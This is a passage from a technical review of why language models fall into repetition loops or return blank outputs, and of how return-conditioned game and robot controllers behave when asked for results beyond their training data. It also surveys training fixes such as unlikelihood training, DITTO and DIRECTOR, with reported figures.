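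The two kinds of loop also relied on partly different attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. Two heads contributed to both, but in natural loops they became fully active only after the passage had occurred twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts for some other reason and copying then takes over. The high early confidence is less informative than it looks, because they had selected natural openings that led to loops.

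*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that internal features linked to endless repetition in Qwen3-8B were also active when the model repeated a user's question or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. The researchers had expected normal repetition to involve different features. Strengthening the features made the model repeat itself and weakening them reduced repetition, but the researchers decided not to suppress them in training in case this damaged normal copying. A control token carries the same risk if its labels don't separate loops from useful repetition, because the model may learn to avoid both.

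### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved. They came back with reasoning models, which write long chains of working before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times.

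With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose responses it was trained to imitate, looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned its teacher's behaviour exactly, it would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. The small model looped more on harder problems, with a rate of 13% on the easiest and 51% on the hardest.

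They use an artificial task to explain how such an error could cause a loop. A model has to find its way through a branching graph, and its training examples are walks that move toward the goal 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would always move toward the goal under greedy decoding. But if there are five branches and the model can't tell which is right, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Returning to the start is then the most probable action, at 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

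Real transformers with 85 million parameters did much the same. With greedy decoding, they reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, whereas guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20%.

Single returns to the start were common in this training data, but the chance of ten in a row at the branching point was 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The model had practically never seen such long loops, but it could produce them because it had seen the single step they repeat. This is a cleaner version of what probably happens with human text, where short repetitions are common but long loops are not.

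Pipis and colleagues then turned 0.1% of the training examples into pure loops between the start and the branching point. The model behaved much as before early in a walk, but once it had looped for a while, its probability of returning to the start rose toward 1. Without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant. So in this task, the model started looping without any examples of loops, but a very small number of them made its loops much harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues think a few highly repetitive documents could have the same effect in ordinary pretraining.

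Another version of the task shows that the problem can be fixed without failure examples. The training walks picked a branch at random and went back to try again if it was wrong. Greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches and reached the goal only 44.43% of the time. When the researchers made the training walks slightly less likely to revisit a branch, success rose to 100% and no branch was visited twice. This change added more examples of the desired behaviour, but no label. The task was small and artificial, and "try something new" was easy to define in it, but is often hard to define in a conversation.

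*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got stuck repeating statements on 10.43% of them. Its base version, which had not gone through the later stages of training, did so on 1.71%. Loops of digits were about equally common in both, at 18.86% for Qwen3-8B and 20.57% for the base version. Closed models looped less often, though Claude Opus 4.1 still did so on 4.71% of the problems with its reasoning mode on.

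In the reasoning models, loops of statements usually followed a stretch full of words like "But" and "Wait", in which the model repeated the same ideas in different words. A label based on shared words, such as the one See and colleagues used, would not detect the repetition until the model began to repeat its wording too.

### When junk is the most probable output

A decoder that searches for the most probable complete output can also fail by returning an empty one. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that this can happen even with a perfect model, although many researchers took it as a sign of bad training. Good outputs split their probability among many wordings, while junk outputs tend to be identical.

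Suppose one in 1,000 translations in a training set is blank, and the rest are spread evenly over N good translations of each sentence. A perfect model gives the blank a probability of 0.001 and each good translation a probability of 0.999/N.

| Good translations (N) | Probability of each | Probability of the blank | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | The good translation |
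| 100 | 0.00999 | 0.001 | A good translation |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.001 | The blank, just barely |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | The blank, by a factor of 1,000 |

In every row, plain sampling returns a good translation 99.9% of the time, but in the last two rows a search for the most probable output always returns a blank. Ten independent choices between two wordings already give 1,024 translations, so the search can return a blank even when the sentence isn't very long.

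More generally, let junk make up a share ε of the data, spread evenly over M junk outputs. A junk output wins when ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to

ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

With ten junk outputs and 20 good ones, junk has to exceed a third of the data for a junk output to be the most probable. If the good outputs are instead 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts for a scientific paper, a share of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. These thresholds are too low for real text, because real wordings are not equally probable and only the most probable good one has to be more probable than the junk. The effect remains as long as good outputs are varied enough.

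Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most probable output of several real models. It was blank for 57.7% of the sentences they gave to a Chinese–English translation model, and for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts to LLaMA-7B. Yet the blank's average probability under LLaMA was only about one in 9,000. Longer sentences led to blanks more often, even though the blank itself became no more probable. The prompts for which LLaMA's most probable output was not blank were mostly factual questions with one right answer. Both patterns fit the argument, since longer and more open-ended tasks have more good answers.

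It doesn't prove that junk in the data was responsible, because none of these models is perfect. Yoshida therefore examines the training data itself in the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2023). Europarl, a collection of European Parliament texts widely used to train translation systems, has 1.9 million German–English pairs. About 0.39% of them pair a German text with a blank, which makes the blank the most common English "text" in the collection. At that rate, if a translation involves eight choices between two equally good wordings, the blank is more probable than any single translation.

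The thesis also describes Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its 52,000 training examples include 28 with a tag that marks a missing output, or about one in 1,900. That tag was Alpaca's most probable complete response to 46 of the 1,000 test prompts. Sampling would produce the tag far less often than 4.6% of the time, and greedy decoding would produce it only if each piece of the tag was the most probable next token. A search for the most probable response can therefore return behaviour learned from a handful of examples, even if nobody would notice that behaviour in ordinary output.

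Yoshida also cites an experiment in which Ott and colleagues (2018) deliberately made 1% of the translations in a training set copies of the source sentence. With a beam search of 20 candidates, this lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 3.3 points. With 10% copies, every decoding method except greedy decoding lost more than half its accuracy.

This explanation does not apply to loops. According to Yoshida, the next repetition in a loop is always highly probable, but ending the text becomes less probable as the loop continues. A complete looping text therefore has a low overall probability. Greedy decoding and beam search produce loops because they build a text piece by piece, whereas an exact search over complete texts would not return looping texts.

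### Removing the blank by conditioning on length

If the good outputs rank just below the junk, we should be able to exclude the junk and take the best of what remains. Yoshida and colleagues did this by searching only among outputs of a chosen length. In terms of Bayes' rule, the label z is now the length, and P(z|x,y) is 1 for outputs of that length and 0 for others. A blank has the wrong length, so its probability becomes zero, while the remaining outputs keep their order.

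One of their test sentences was a Chinese headline about a bomb that killed four people at a Thai tourist site. The translation model's most probable output was blank. Its most probable six-token output was "Four people were killed." Its most probable twelve-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which was only about a fifth as probable as the blank.

This was fairly typical. In a random sample of ten sentences for which the model preferred a blank, the best twelve-token translation was grammatical for eight. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to finish short stories did even better, with sensible endings in all 30 sampled cases. The researchers had worried that removing the blanks would only expose loops, and it didn't. But the exact search was too slow for outputs over twelve tokens, and a sentence has hardly any room to repeat within that length.

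The method used no retraining or control token and, like a repetition penalty, needs no failure examples. With a control token for length, a model would have to learn the connection between the token and output length from data. Even a dataset with no empty outputs would provide plenty of contrast for this, because good outputs vary in length.

Other kinds of junk are harder to define. When LLaMA's most probable output was not blank, it often repeated the prompt. To avoid several such failures at once, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaMA's responses to 14,000 instructions and used it to guide a beam search. A separate scoring model had sorted these responses into good and bad, and 82.4% counted as bad, so the classifier had many examples of failure. Human raters preferred the guided responses 55.0% of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5% of the time.

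### Rare or absent?

Whether loops are absent from the data depends on how severe a loop has to be. If sentences in WikiText-103 average 25 words, a rate of 0.02% is roughly 800 directly repeated sentences. That is rare, but a model could still learn something from 800 labelled examples. But most are presumably single repeats, and a sentence repeated 20 times may not occur at all.

PersonaChat is smaller, with perhaps 125,000 messages in its training conversations, so the same rate would give about 25 repeats. The true number could be much higher or lower because chat differs from encyclopaedia articles, but an estimate this small is consistent with mild repetition being rare in PersonaChat and severe repetition being absent.

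Checking only the fine-tuning data may miss a failure learned in pretraining. The short-story dataset contained no empty stories, but the model fine-tuned on it still gave an empty output a probability of four or five in 10,000, and this was the most likely output for 28.7% of stories. Yoshida thinks the model retained this behaviour from pretraining.

Filtering may not make a failure absent in any useful sense either. Europarl also contains translations that break off early, including a German sentence about song lyrics whose whole translation is "And". Yoshida argues that someone who had seen such cases would not think a completely blank translation very unlikely, even if a filter had removed every blank from the training set. A model that gives blanks some probability after such filtering is technically wrong about its data, but its estimate is reasonable.

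Small tests can also miss failures in a model's output. *One Byte, One Token* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, before its conversion to bytes, did not repeat itself in three runs of a long Chinese task, but repeated itself in two of ten runs. A model that fails 20% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

Alpaca's developers could have found the 28 tagged examples and deleted or labelled them. For severe loops, developers have no comparable examples to find. Models learn these loops from ordinary repetition, and deleting that repetition would also delete most of what makes a text coherent.

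## Game and robot controllers asked for results their data never reached

Researchers who train controllers for games and robots have the opposite problem to See and colleagues. Their recordings contain plenty of bad play, but no play as good as they want. Many of them label each recording with how well it went, then ask the trained model for a high value. Their results show what a model does when a user asks for a value that never occurred in training.

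### Labelling each recording with its score

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out for itself. Each recording, or trajectory, is a sequence of states (what the screen or robot looks like), actions and rewards. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, labelled every step t of a trajectory with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end:

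Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Their model, also called the Decision Transformer, reads the sequence R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂ and so on, and learns to predict each action from what comes before it. The return is the control variable. During play there are no future rewards to add up, so the user sets a target, such as an expert's score. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. (Quark later adapted the idea to text.)

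The method works well when good results are rare but present in the data. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room and use it two rooms later, which random actions achieved 3.1% of the time. After training on 1,000 random recordings, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time. A model that imitated all the recordings without labels succeeded 1.4% of the time. One that imitated only the successful recordings reached 69.9%, so the label helped here mainly by separating the good recordings from the rest.

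Bad recordings can still be useful. On the Atari game Breakout, where data was scarce, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, where 100 is a professional gamer's score. Imitating only the best 10% of the data scored 28.5. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which applies the method to traffic signals, reports that training only on expert recordings made the main result 33.7% worse. It attributes this to the lack of contrast between high and low returns, although expert recordings probably also cover fewer situations.

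### Asking for 80 when the best score is 50

In a hypothetical game of ten turns, players choose a speed from 1 to 10 each turn and earn that many points. Each recorded player kept to one speed for the whole game, and none went faster than 5, so the scores run from 10 to 50. A user then asks a controller trained on these games for a score of 80.

By Bayes' rule, asking for a return g in state s multiplies the ordinary probability of each action a by P(g|s,a)/P(g|s). No recording scored 80, so for g = 80 both P(g|s,a) and P(g|s) are zero, and the data does not define the resulting ratio, 0/0.

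The model will still produce an action when asked for a score above any in its data, and that action won't be pure noise. An unused control token has its own vector, which training never changes. The Decision Transformer instead multiplies the score by learned weights to get its vector, so 80 lies further along the same line as 40 and 50. But training doesn't cover how the rest of the network responds that far along. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request, which the training objective does not constrain.

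At least three rules fit the recordings equally well:

| Rule the model might learn | Score when asked for 30 | When asked for 50 | When asked for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the target by the turns left | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| The same, but never go faster than 5 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| The same up to 5, and erratic beyond that | 30 | 50 | Anything from 10 to 100 |

The user hopes for the first rule, but it could be the worst one if the real game had a crash at speed 6, because the recordings contain no sign of that crash.

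Under the second rule, the request also becomes more extreme as the game goes on. After one turn at speed 5, the target is 75 points with nine turns left, or 8.3 points per turn. On the last turn the target is 35 points, although no recorded player had more than 5 left to earn at that stage.

### What controllers do beyond the recorded range

All three outcomes occur in practice. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns rose with requested returns on every task they tested. On a few Atari games, including Seaquest, the model could exceed the best score in its data. The standard of play was low, though, which left a lot of room for improvement. The model averaged 2.5 on Seaquest, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100.

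In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) trained controllers for simulated walking robots on recordings of mostly weaker performance, then asked them for an expert's return (total reward). They compared the Decision Transformer with the method from *RvS* (2021), a simpler network that sees only the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. RvS followed the request up to about the best recorded return, but its performance often collapsed beyond that. On one dataset for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored −0.4 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The collapse was worst when few recordings had high returns.

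The Decision Transformer's performance instead stayed steady when the requested return was outside the recorded range. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that its attention mechanism could ignore such a return token. To test this, they merged the return with the state so that the model could not process one without the other. Performance then fell quickly once the request left the recorded range, so the original model seems to have stayed stable by ignoring the request.

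Their fix gives high-return recordings more weight and adds artificial labels. For the top 5% of recordings, they raise the labelled return by a random amount, to at least the best return in the dataset, and train the model to produce the same recorded actions. In the ten-turn game, a 50-point recording would also appear with labels such as 60 or 80, which teaches the model the second rule in the table. Across nine datasets, the fix raised the average score from 64.6 to 76.5 for RvS and from 66.7 to 71.9 for the Decision Transformer. It prevents a collapse, but the models still do not achieve the requested return, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether any method can make them do so reliably.

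Even inside the recorded range, the label may have little effect. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports large gaps between requested and achieved returns in several existing models. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the request. Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match on the same robot, using recordings from an agent at many stages of training, so their labels varied widely. A difference in data may explain some of the disagreement.

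### When the method provably works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which an ideal model comes close to the return a user asks for. Recorded play must reach exactly that return with probability at least α from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, with a chance of at most ε per step that an action has an unusual result. The target must also fall by each reward earned, as it does in the Decision Transformer. For a game of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

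requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

With no randomness, ε is zero and any return in the data is achievable, however rare. A user who asks for the best possible return then gets the best possible play if some recordings reached that return. If none did, α is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, as with the request for 80.

A little randomness makes rare returns much less reliable. In a ten-step game with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points if half the recordings reached the requested return. If only 1% did, the bound is 10.2 points, which is useless because the maximum score is 10.

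Asking a model for a rare high score can make it perform worse, because that score may have been luck. Suppose a safe action always scores 0.99, while a gamble scores 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. The players in the training data chose each action half the time and averaged 0.5. Only gambling produced a score of 1, so a model asked for 1 always gambles, and its average falls to 0.01.

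This is consistent with *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which proves that imitating successful recordings exactly can never lower the success rate. If success means scoring exactly 1, the model's success rate rose from 0.5% to 1%. The user cared about the average score, which the label did not measure. Russo's proof also assumes that success is possible under the recorded behaviour, so it does not apply when someone asks for an unseen score.

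Where Russo's result does apply, the gain can be tiny, because the success label changes behaviour only as much as the recorded choices affected the outcome. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and recorded players chose them equally often, conditioning on success selects the better one only 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

Even without randomness, the data can also contain too few examples of high returns to be useful. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game in which only a request for a very high return leads to the right first move. In a game of H steps, recorded players reach such returns with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), or at most one recording in ten billion for a game of 20 steps.

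They found a milder version of this in a simulation of a point moving around a plane. One scoring rule gave +1 for each step in a goal area and −1 for each step in a larger ring around it. Hardly any random walks that crossed the ring finished with a positive total, and neither return-conditioned method learned to get a positive total. Both did well under a rule that gave more reward for being closer to the goal. The walks were the same under both rules, so changing the reward labels was enough to make them useful.

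### Good steps from different recordings

Sometimes every step of a good plan is in the data, but no single recording contains them all. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with three places, A, B and C. Players who start at A go to C half the time, and there they always choose a losing action and score 0. Players who start at B go to C, choose the winning action and score 1. The best plan from A is to go to C and win, but no recording that starts at A has a score of 1, so a request for 1 at A is outside the data.

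Dynamic programming, the usual alternative to return labels, handles this easily. It estimates the value of each place from the best action known there. C has a value of 1, so moving from A to C also has a value of 1. A return label, by contrast, describes a whole recording, and the recordings that went from A to C all have the label 0.

A neural network might still generalise across the gap, so the researchers tested this with two kinds of recordings that together showed a route to a goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed because it conditions on everything that has happened so far, and every recording with the same beginning had missed the goal. When the researchers added recordings that left the start in another direction, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier because it followed the most common route until it reached a place from which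 recordings led to the goal, not because of the label.

Chen and colleagues did get optimal paths through a small graph from a model trained only on random walks. But at each point the model generated a new target, the highest return that seemed possible from there, instead of counting down from a fixed request. This helps only partly in the three-place example, where targets of 0 at A and 1 at C would succeed half the time.

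Yang and Zhang combine return labels with dynamic programming. They train a second network, Q, to estimate the total reward that follows each action. During training, they raise or lower the request at random and penalise the model if the higher request leads to an action with a lower Q. They prove that, as the request grows without limit, the model's choice approaches the action with the highest Q. An extremely high request should therefore produce the best play Q can identify, instead of erratic play. But the proof assumes that the recordings cover every possible action, so it would not apply to the ten-turn game, where nobody went faster than 5.

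### Relabelling paths so that both outcomes occur

Researchers can't accurately label a game that scored 50 as an 80, but they can label the same path as either avoiding a region or entering it, depending on where they place the region. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, used this to train a controller called RADT entirely on random movements.

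In RADT's main test, a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal without passing through a box, although nothing physically stops it. Before the arm moves, RADT receives tokens that give the position and size of the box, the position of the goal, and an indicator z, which is 1 for a path that avoids the box and 0 for one that enters it. At test time, z is always 1.

To make the training data, a program takes each random path and treats its end point as the goal. It then places a box, checks whether the path enters it, and sets z to match. Finally, it copies the path and draws new boxes until the outcome is the opposite. Every path therefore appears once with each value of z, so the model can learn what z means only by comparing the path with the box. A second training loss makes the model predict at each step whether the arm is inside the box.

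Li and Zitnik trained RADT on boxes at most 0.16 wide and tested it on boxes up to 0.24 wide. The table gives the average share of time spent inside the box. They retrained AM-Lag, a competing method, for every width.

| Box width | RADT | RADT without box relabelling | AM-Lag, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.18 | 10.7% | 51.6% | 11.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% | 65.4% | 25.5% |
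| 0.22 | 24.7% | 66.7% | 38.7% |
| 0.24 | 40.9% | 78.4% | 45.7% |

RADT reached the goal at least 97.8% of the time at every width. The version without relabelling still had the indicator z, but used the boxes that were present when the arm moved at random. Relabelling was clearly important, though maybe not only because it balanced the outcomes. The program also placed boxes inside the bends of a path, so the arm appeared to be going around them.

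Removing z raised the time inside a box of width 0.16 to 62.9%. Training only on successful paths, also without z, was hardly better, at 61.4%. This is surprising, because the correct behaviour for z = 1 depends only on the successful examples, so an ideal model would lose nothing by training without the failures. Li and Zitnik conclude that the model needs failure examples to learn what to avoid. The second loss may also have become useless, since the arm is never inside a box in a successful path.

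The larger boxes are a less demanding test than the request for 80. Their widths are outside the training range, but the random movements may well include detours wide enough to avoid them. RADT still spent about eight times as much of its time inside the largest box as inside the familiar one. AM-Lag also got much worse despite retraining, so some of the decline comes from the task itself. Replacing 30% of the random data with expert paths, which took wider detours, reduced the time inside large boxes, but the arm then reached the goal only 79.4% of the time at the largest width.

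RADT performed better when given extra regions to avoid. In a maze, after training with at most three such regions, it matched a retrained AM-Lag at ten, spending about 16% of its time inside them. At 20 regions, RADT's share rose to 29.3%, compared with 24.4% for AM-Lag.

Li and Zitnik also tested a request that was impossible to satisfy. In a simulation of gene activity in heart cells, they told RADT to avoid the state in which the cell started. In their example, it left that state after three steps instead of five.

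RADT shows that a transformer can learn a label that, like the PersonaChat repetition label, describes a relation, given enough examples of both outcomes. The chatbot equivalent of moving the box would be to copy a human reply into the speaker's earlier turns, which would make the reply repetitive without changing it.

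## Teaching a model to avoid repetition by supplying it

See and colleagues suggested adding repetitive examples to the training data. Ordinary training on these examples would make the model repeat itself more, because the standard loss raises the probability of whatever the data contains. A control token avoids this by tying the repetition to a label that nobody selects when generating text. Other methods need no control token. Unlikelihood training and DITTO use a loss that makes repetition less probable, while DIRECTOR trains a classifier to recognise repetition and applies it as the model generates text.

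### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a transformer on WikiText-103 and had it continue articles with greedy decoding. Of the four-word sequences in its continuations, 44.2% were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. To reduce this, they added a second part to the loss. If C is a set of words that the model should avoid at some position, the unlikelihood loss is

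−Σ log(1 − P(c | preceding words)), summed over every word c in C

This mirrors the usual loss. An unwanted word adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a probability of zero, one bit if the probability is 1/2, and 6.6 bits if it is 0.99.

The token-level version trains on human text. C contains every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the actual next token. At the last word of "I like tea. I like coffee", training raises the probability of "coffee" and lowers the probabilities of "I", "like", "tea" and the full stop. The passage contains no loop, so this version supplies no failure examples.

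The sequence-level version does supply repetition, because the model writes the text. It reads 50 tokens of an article and adds 100 more by greedy decoding. A program then finds every token in a repeated sequence of words, and the loss lowers the probability of each one at its position. Welleck and colleagues used this loss for about half of 1,500 extra training updates and the model's previous loss for the rest. The original training took up to 150,000 updates.

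| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences, greedy decoding | Same, beam search | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The sequence-level loss alone removed much more repetition than the token-level loss, without worsening perplexity. This is consistent with the model needing to train on repetitive loops, which human text almost never contains.

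Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both losses to the baseline in 82% of comparisons. They also preferred it to nucleus sampling (59%) and to beam search with repetition blocking (60%), but those two results could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to the same two methods in 83% and 74% of comparisons, so the evidence that it beats other decoding methods comes mainly from them.

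A successful fix for repetition isn't good evidence about its cause. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the ordinary loss is a primary cause because changing it reduces repetition, but Guan and Huang later nearly eliminated loops by changing only the training data.

The method can also shift probability from a repeated word to irrelevant ones. By Welleck and colleagues' formula for the gradient, if both parts of the loss have equal weight and an unwanted word has a probability above 0.5, the update raises the probability of every other word in the vocabulary. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this their main criticism in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. They also object that treating all earlier words as mistakes makes the training signal very noisy.

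Their alternative raises the score of the correct next word relative to the scores of the 60 words before it and leaves the rest of the vocabulary alone. With GPT-2 Small and greedy decoding, it reduced duplicate four-word sequences from 50.9% to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the two unlikelihood losses together. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect on perplexity as minor, which is true for passages of 512 tokens, where it rose from 18.01 to 18.72. On passages of 50 tokens, perplexity more than doubled, from 25.95 to 64.01.

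### DITTO: inventing the loops

Sequence-level unlikelihood training is slow because the model has to generate text one token at a time before it can train on it. Xu and colleagues, who had found that a sentence becomes more probable each time it recurs, skip this step by constructing the repetitive text directly. Their method, DITTO, picks a random sentence from the training articles, keeps the text before it, and repeats the sentence until the example reaches the model's maximum length of 1,536 tokens.

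Training then teaches the model to make each copy less probable than the last. For token l of copy n, the loss is

−log(1 − |P(token l of copy n) − λ × P(token l of copy n−1)|)

The program treats the probability in the earlier copy as a fixed number, so training adjusts only the probability in the later copy. The loss is zero when the later probability is λ times the earlier one.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and the word "oranges" has a probability of 0.4 in the first copy of a sentence and 0.6 in the second. The target for the second copy is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The gap is 0.4, so the loss is −log₂(0.6), or 0.74 bits, and the update lowers the probability. If training overshoots and the probability falls to 0.05, the gap is 0.15 and the loss is 0.23 bits, so the update raises the probability. A model that met every target would give "oranges" a probability of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, and less than one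 in 2,500 after ten halvings.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their WikiText-103 model for 10,000 steps, half of them with this loss and half with the ordinary one. The table shows their results with greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
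|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.20% | 14.50% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.30% | 7.40% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.60% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.01% | | |

DITTO halved the number of duplicate four-word sequences but left twenty times as many as in human text. One likely reason is that it trained only on repeats of whole sentences. Unlikelihood training removed more repetition, yet human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons, so a low repetition rate alone is a poor measure of quality. Xu and colleagues say the unlikelihood model often wrote continuations unrelated to the article.

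When the researchers trained on invented loops of only 150 tokens, the model learned not to continue short loops, but its probability of continuing a loop gradually rose again as the text grew longer. Training on mild examples of a failure may not be enough to prevent severe ones.

DITTO resembles the data augmentation that See and colleagues proposed, and it partly answers the question they left open by showing that a transformer can learn from artificial examples to compare what it is about to write with what it has already written. But DITTO lowers the probability of repetition directly, so its success doesn't show that the PersonaChat chatbot could have learned the same thing through a control token.

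The benefit is much smaller with sampling. With nucleus sampling, duplicates made up 1.40% of four-word sequences in the baseline's text and 0.98% in DITTO's, both close to the human rate of 1.10%. Judges still preferred DITTO's text 65% of the time.

### DIRECTOR: a classifier trained on the model's own loops

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) argue in *DIRECTOR* that ordinary training cannot use negative examples, and suggest that this is why control tokens had only moderate success against repetition in Quark, a method from the same year. DIRECTOR keeps the ordinary loss for normal text and uses negative examples to train a classifier.

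The researchers first had GPT-2 Medium generate text by greedy decoding. A program labelled each token according to whether it belonged to a repeated sequence. They then added a second output layer to the model, which estimates for every word in the vocabulary how likely it is to be acceptable as the next word. At each step of generation, the program combines the two outputs:

P(next word) = P_LM(word) × P_class(acceptable | word)^γ / Z

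P_LM is the ordinary prediction, P_class comes from the classifier, γ sets the classifier's strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the ordinary prediction gives 0.6 to a word that would continue a loop and 0.2 to a fresh one, while the classifier gives them 0.05 and 0.9 respectively. With γ at 1, the products are 0.03 and 0.18, so the fresh word becomes six times as probable as the one that continues the loop.

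This is the same Bayes' rule calculation that describes an ideal control token, but DIRECTOR has an explicit labeller. The researchers can train the labeller on as many failures as they like and strengthen it later by raising γ.

Because the classifier shares almost the whole network with the language model, it adds little computation. In tests on toxic conversations, a reply took 0.32 seconds with the classifier, compared with 0.23 for the plain model and 1.99 for FUDGE, an earlier method with a separate classifier.

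Arora and colleagues measured repetition with a score that counts repeated sequences of one to five words and gives longer ones more weight. The score also counts words copied from the prompt.

| Method | Repeat score | Average length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 74.75 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 37.2 |
| GPT-2 with blocking of repeated three-word sequences | 20.99 | 44.2 |
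| Best DIRECTOR variant | 20.50 | 30.3 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 29.7 |

The score depends on length, since shorter texts have less room for repetition. Blocking produced texts almost 50% longer than DIRECTOR's and got nearly the same score, so these figures give no reason to prefer DIRECTOR for preventing exact repetition. When the researchers fixed DIRECTOR's output at 52 tokens, it scored 35.95, still less than half the baseline's score. Most of the remaining repetition was of single words.

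The stronger argument for DIRECTOR is that it can handle flaws no simple program can define. With blocking, the model tended to repeat a statement in slightly different words. In one example, it wrote that a Star Wars panel would be at a convention centre, then that a similar panel would be at the same location. DIRECTOR avoided this in the examples the researchers chose to show. They also trained it on comments that people had labelled as toxic or safe, and the share of its replies that a separate classifier labelled safe rose from 60.7% to 90.3%.

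### What the methods need

| Method | Where the failures come from | Does it need a repetition detector? | Does the model have to generate text for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level unlikelihood | None supplied | Only a list of earlier words | No |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | The model's current output | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| DITTO | Copied human sentences | No | No |
| DIRECTOR | Saved output from the original model | Yes | Yes, but only beforehand |

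Supplying failures with DITTO takes the least work, but it works only if developers know what the failure looks like and can construct examples of it. Methods that sample from the model find failures nobody anticipated, as long as the detector catches them. Only DIRECTOR needs an extra component at inference.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports an argument by Li and colleagues that would make supplying failures less important. They hold that earlier fixes for repetition all work by penalising repetition in the training data. That fits token-level unlikelihood training well, but it fits the sequence-level version less well, since that version penalises repetition that the data doesn't contain and removed far more repetition than the token-level version did.

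In *Learning to Diversify Neural Text Generation via Degenerative Model*, Hong, Park and Choo (2023) try to avoid defining the failure. They noticed that models learn repetitive and generic text faster than varied text, so they train one model briefly, then let it learn only from the tokens it already predicts well, which makes it more repetitive and generic than usual. While training a second model, they add the first model's log-probabilities to the second's before computing part of the loss. Learning what the first model already predicts then does little to reduce that part of the loss, so training concentrates on what the first model predicts poorly.

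With top-k sampling on WikiText-103, this reduced looping outputs from 1.3% to 0.8%, about as well as unlikelihood training (0.7%), and produced more varied vocabulary. But text that a model learns easily can also be good. In a test on news summaries, the method made the wording more original but lowered ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries, from 40.64 to 38.54. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing whatever a model learns easily may have unintended effects.

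### When repetition is useful

Human writers often reuse words. In Welleck and colleagues' data, 49% of words had already appeared among the previous 128. The ordinary model predicted such a word 62% of the time, which was too often, but the right rate was well above zero.

Several of the training methods reduced repetition below the human rate. With nucleus sampling, the combined unlikelihood losses cut duplicate four-word sequences to 0.08%, less than a tenth of the human rate. In Jiang and colleagues' greedy outputs, 22% of single words were repeats, compared with 30% in human text.

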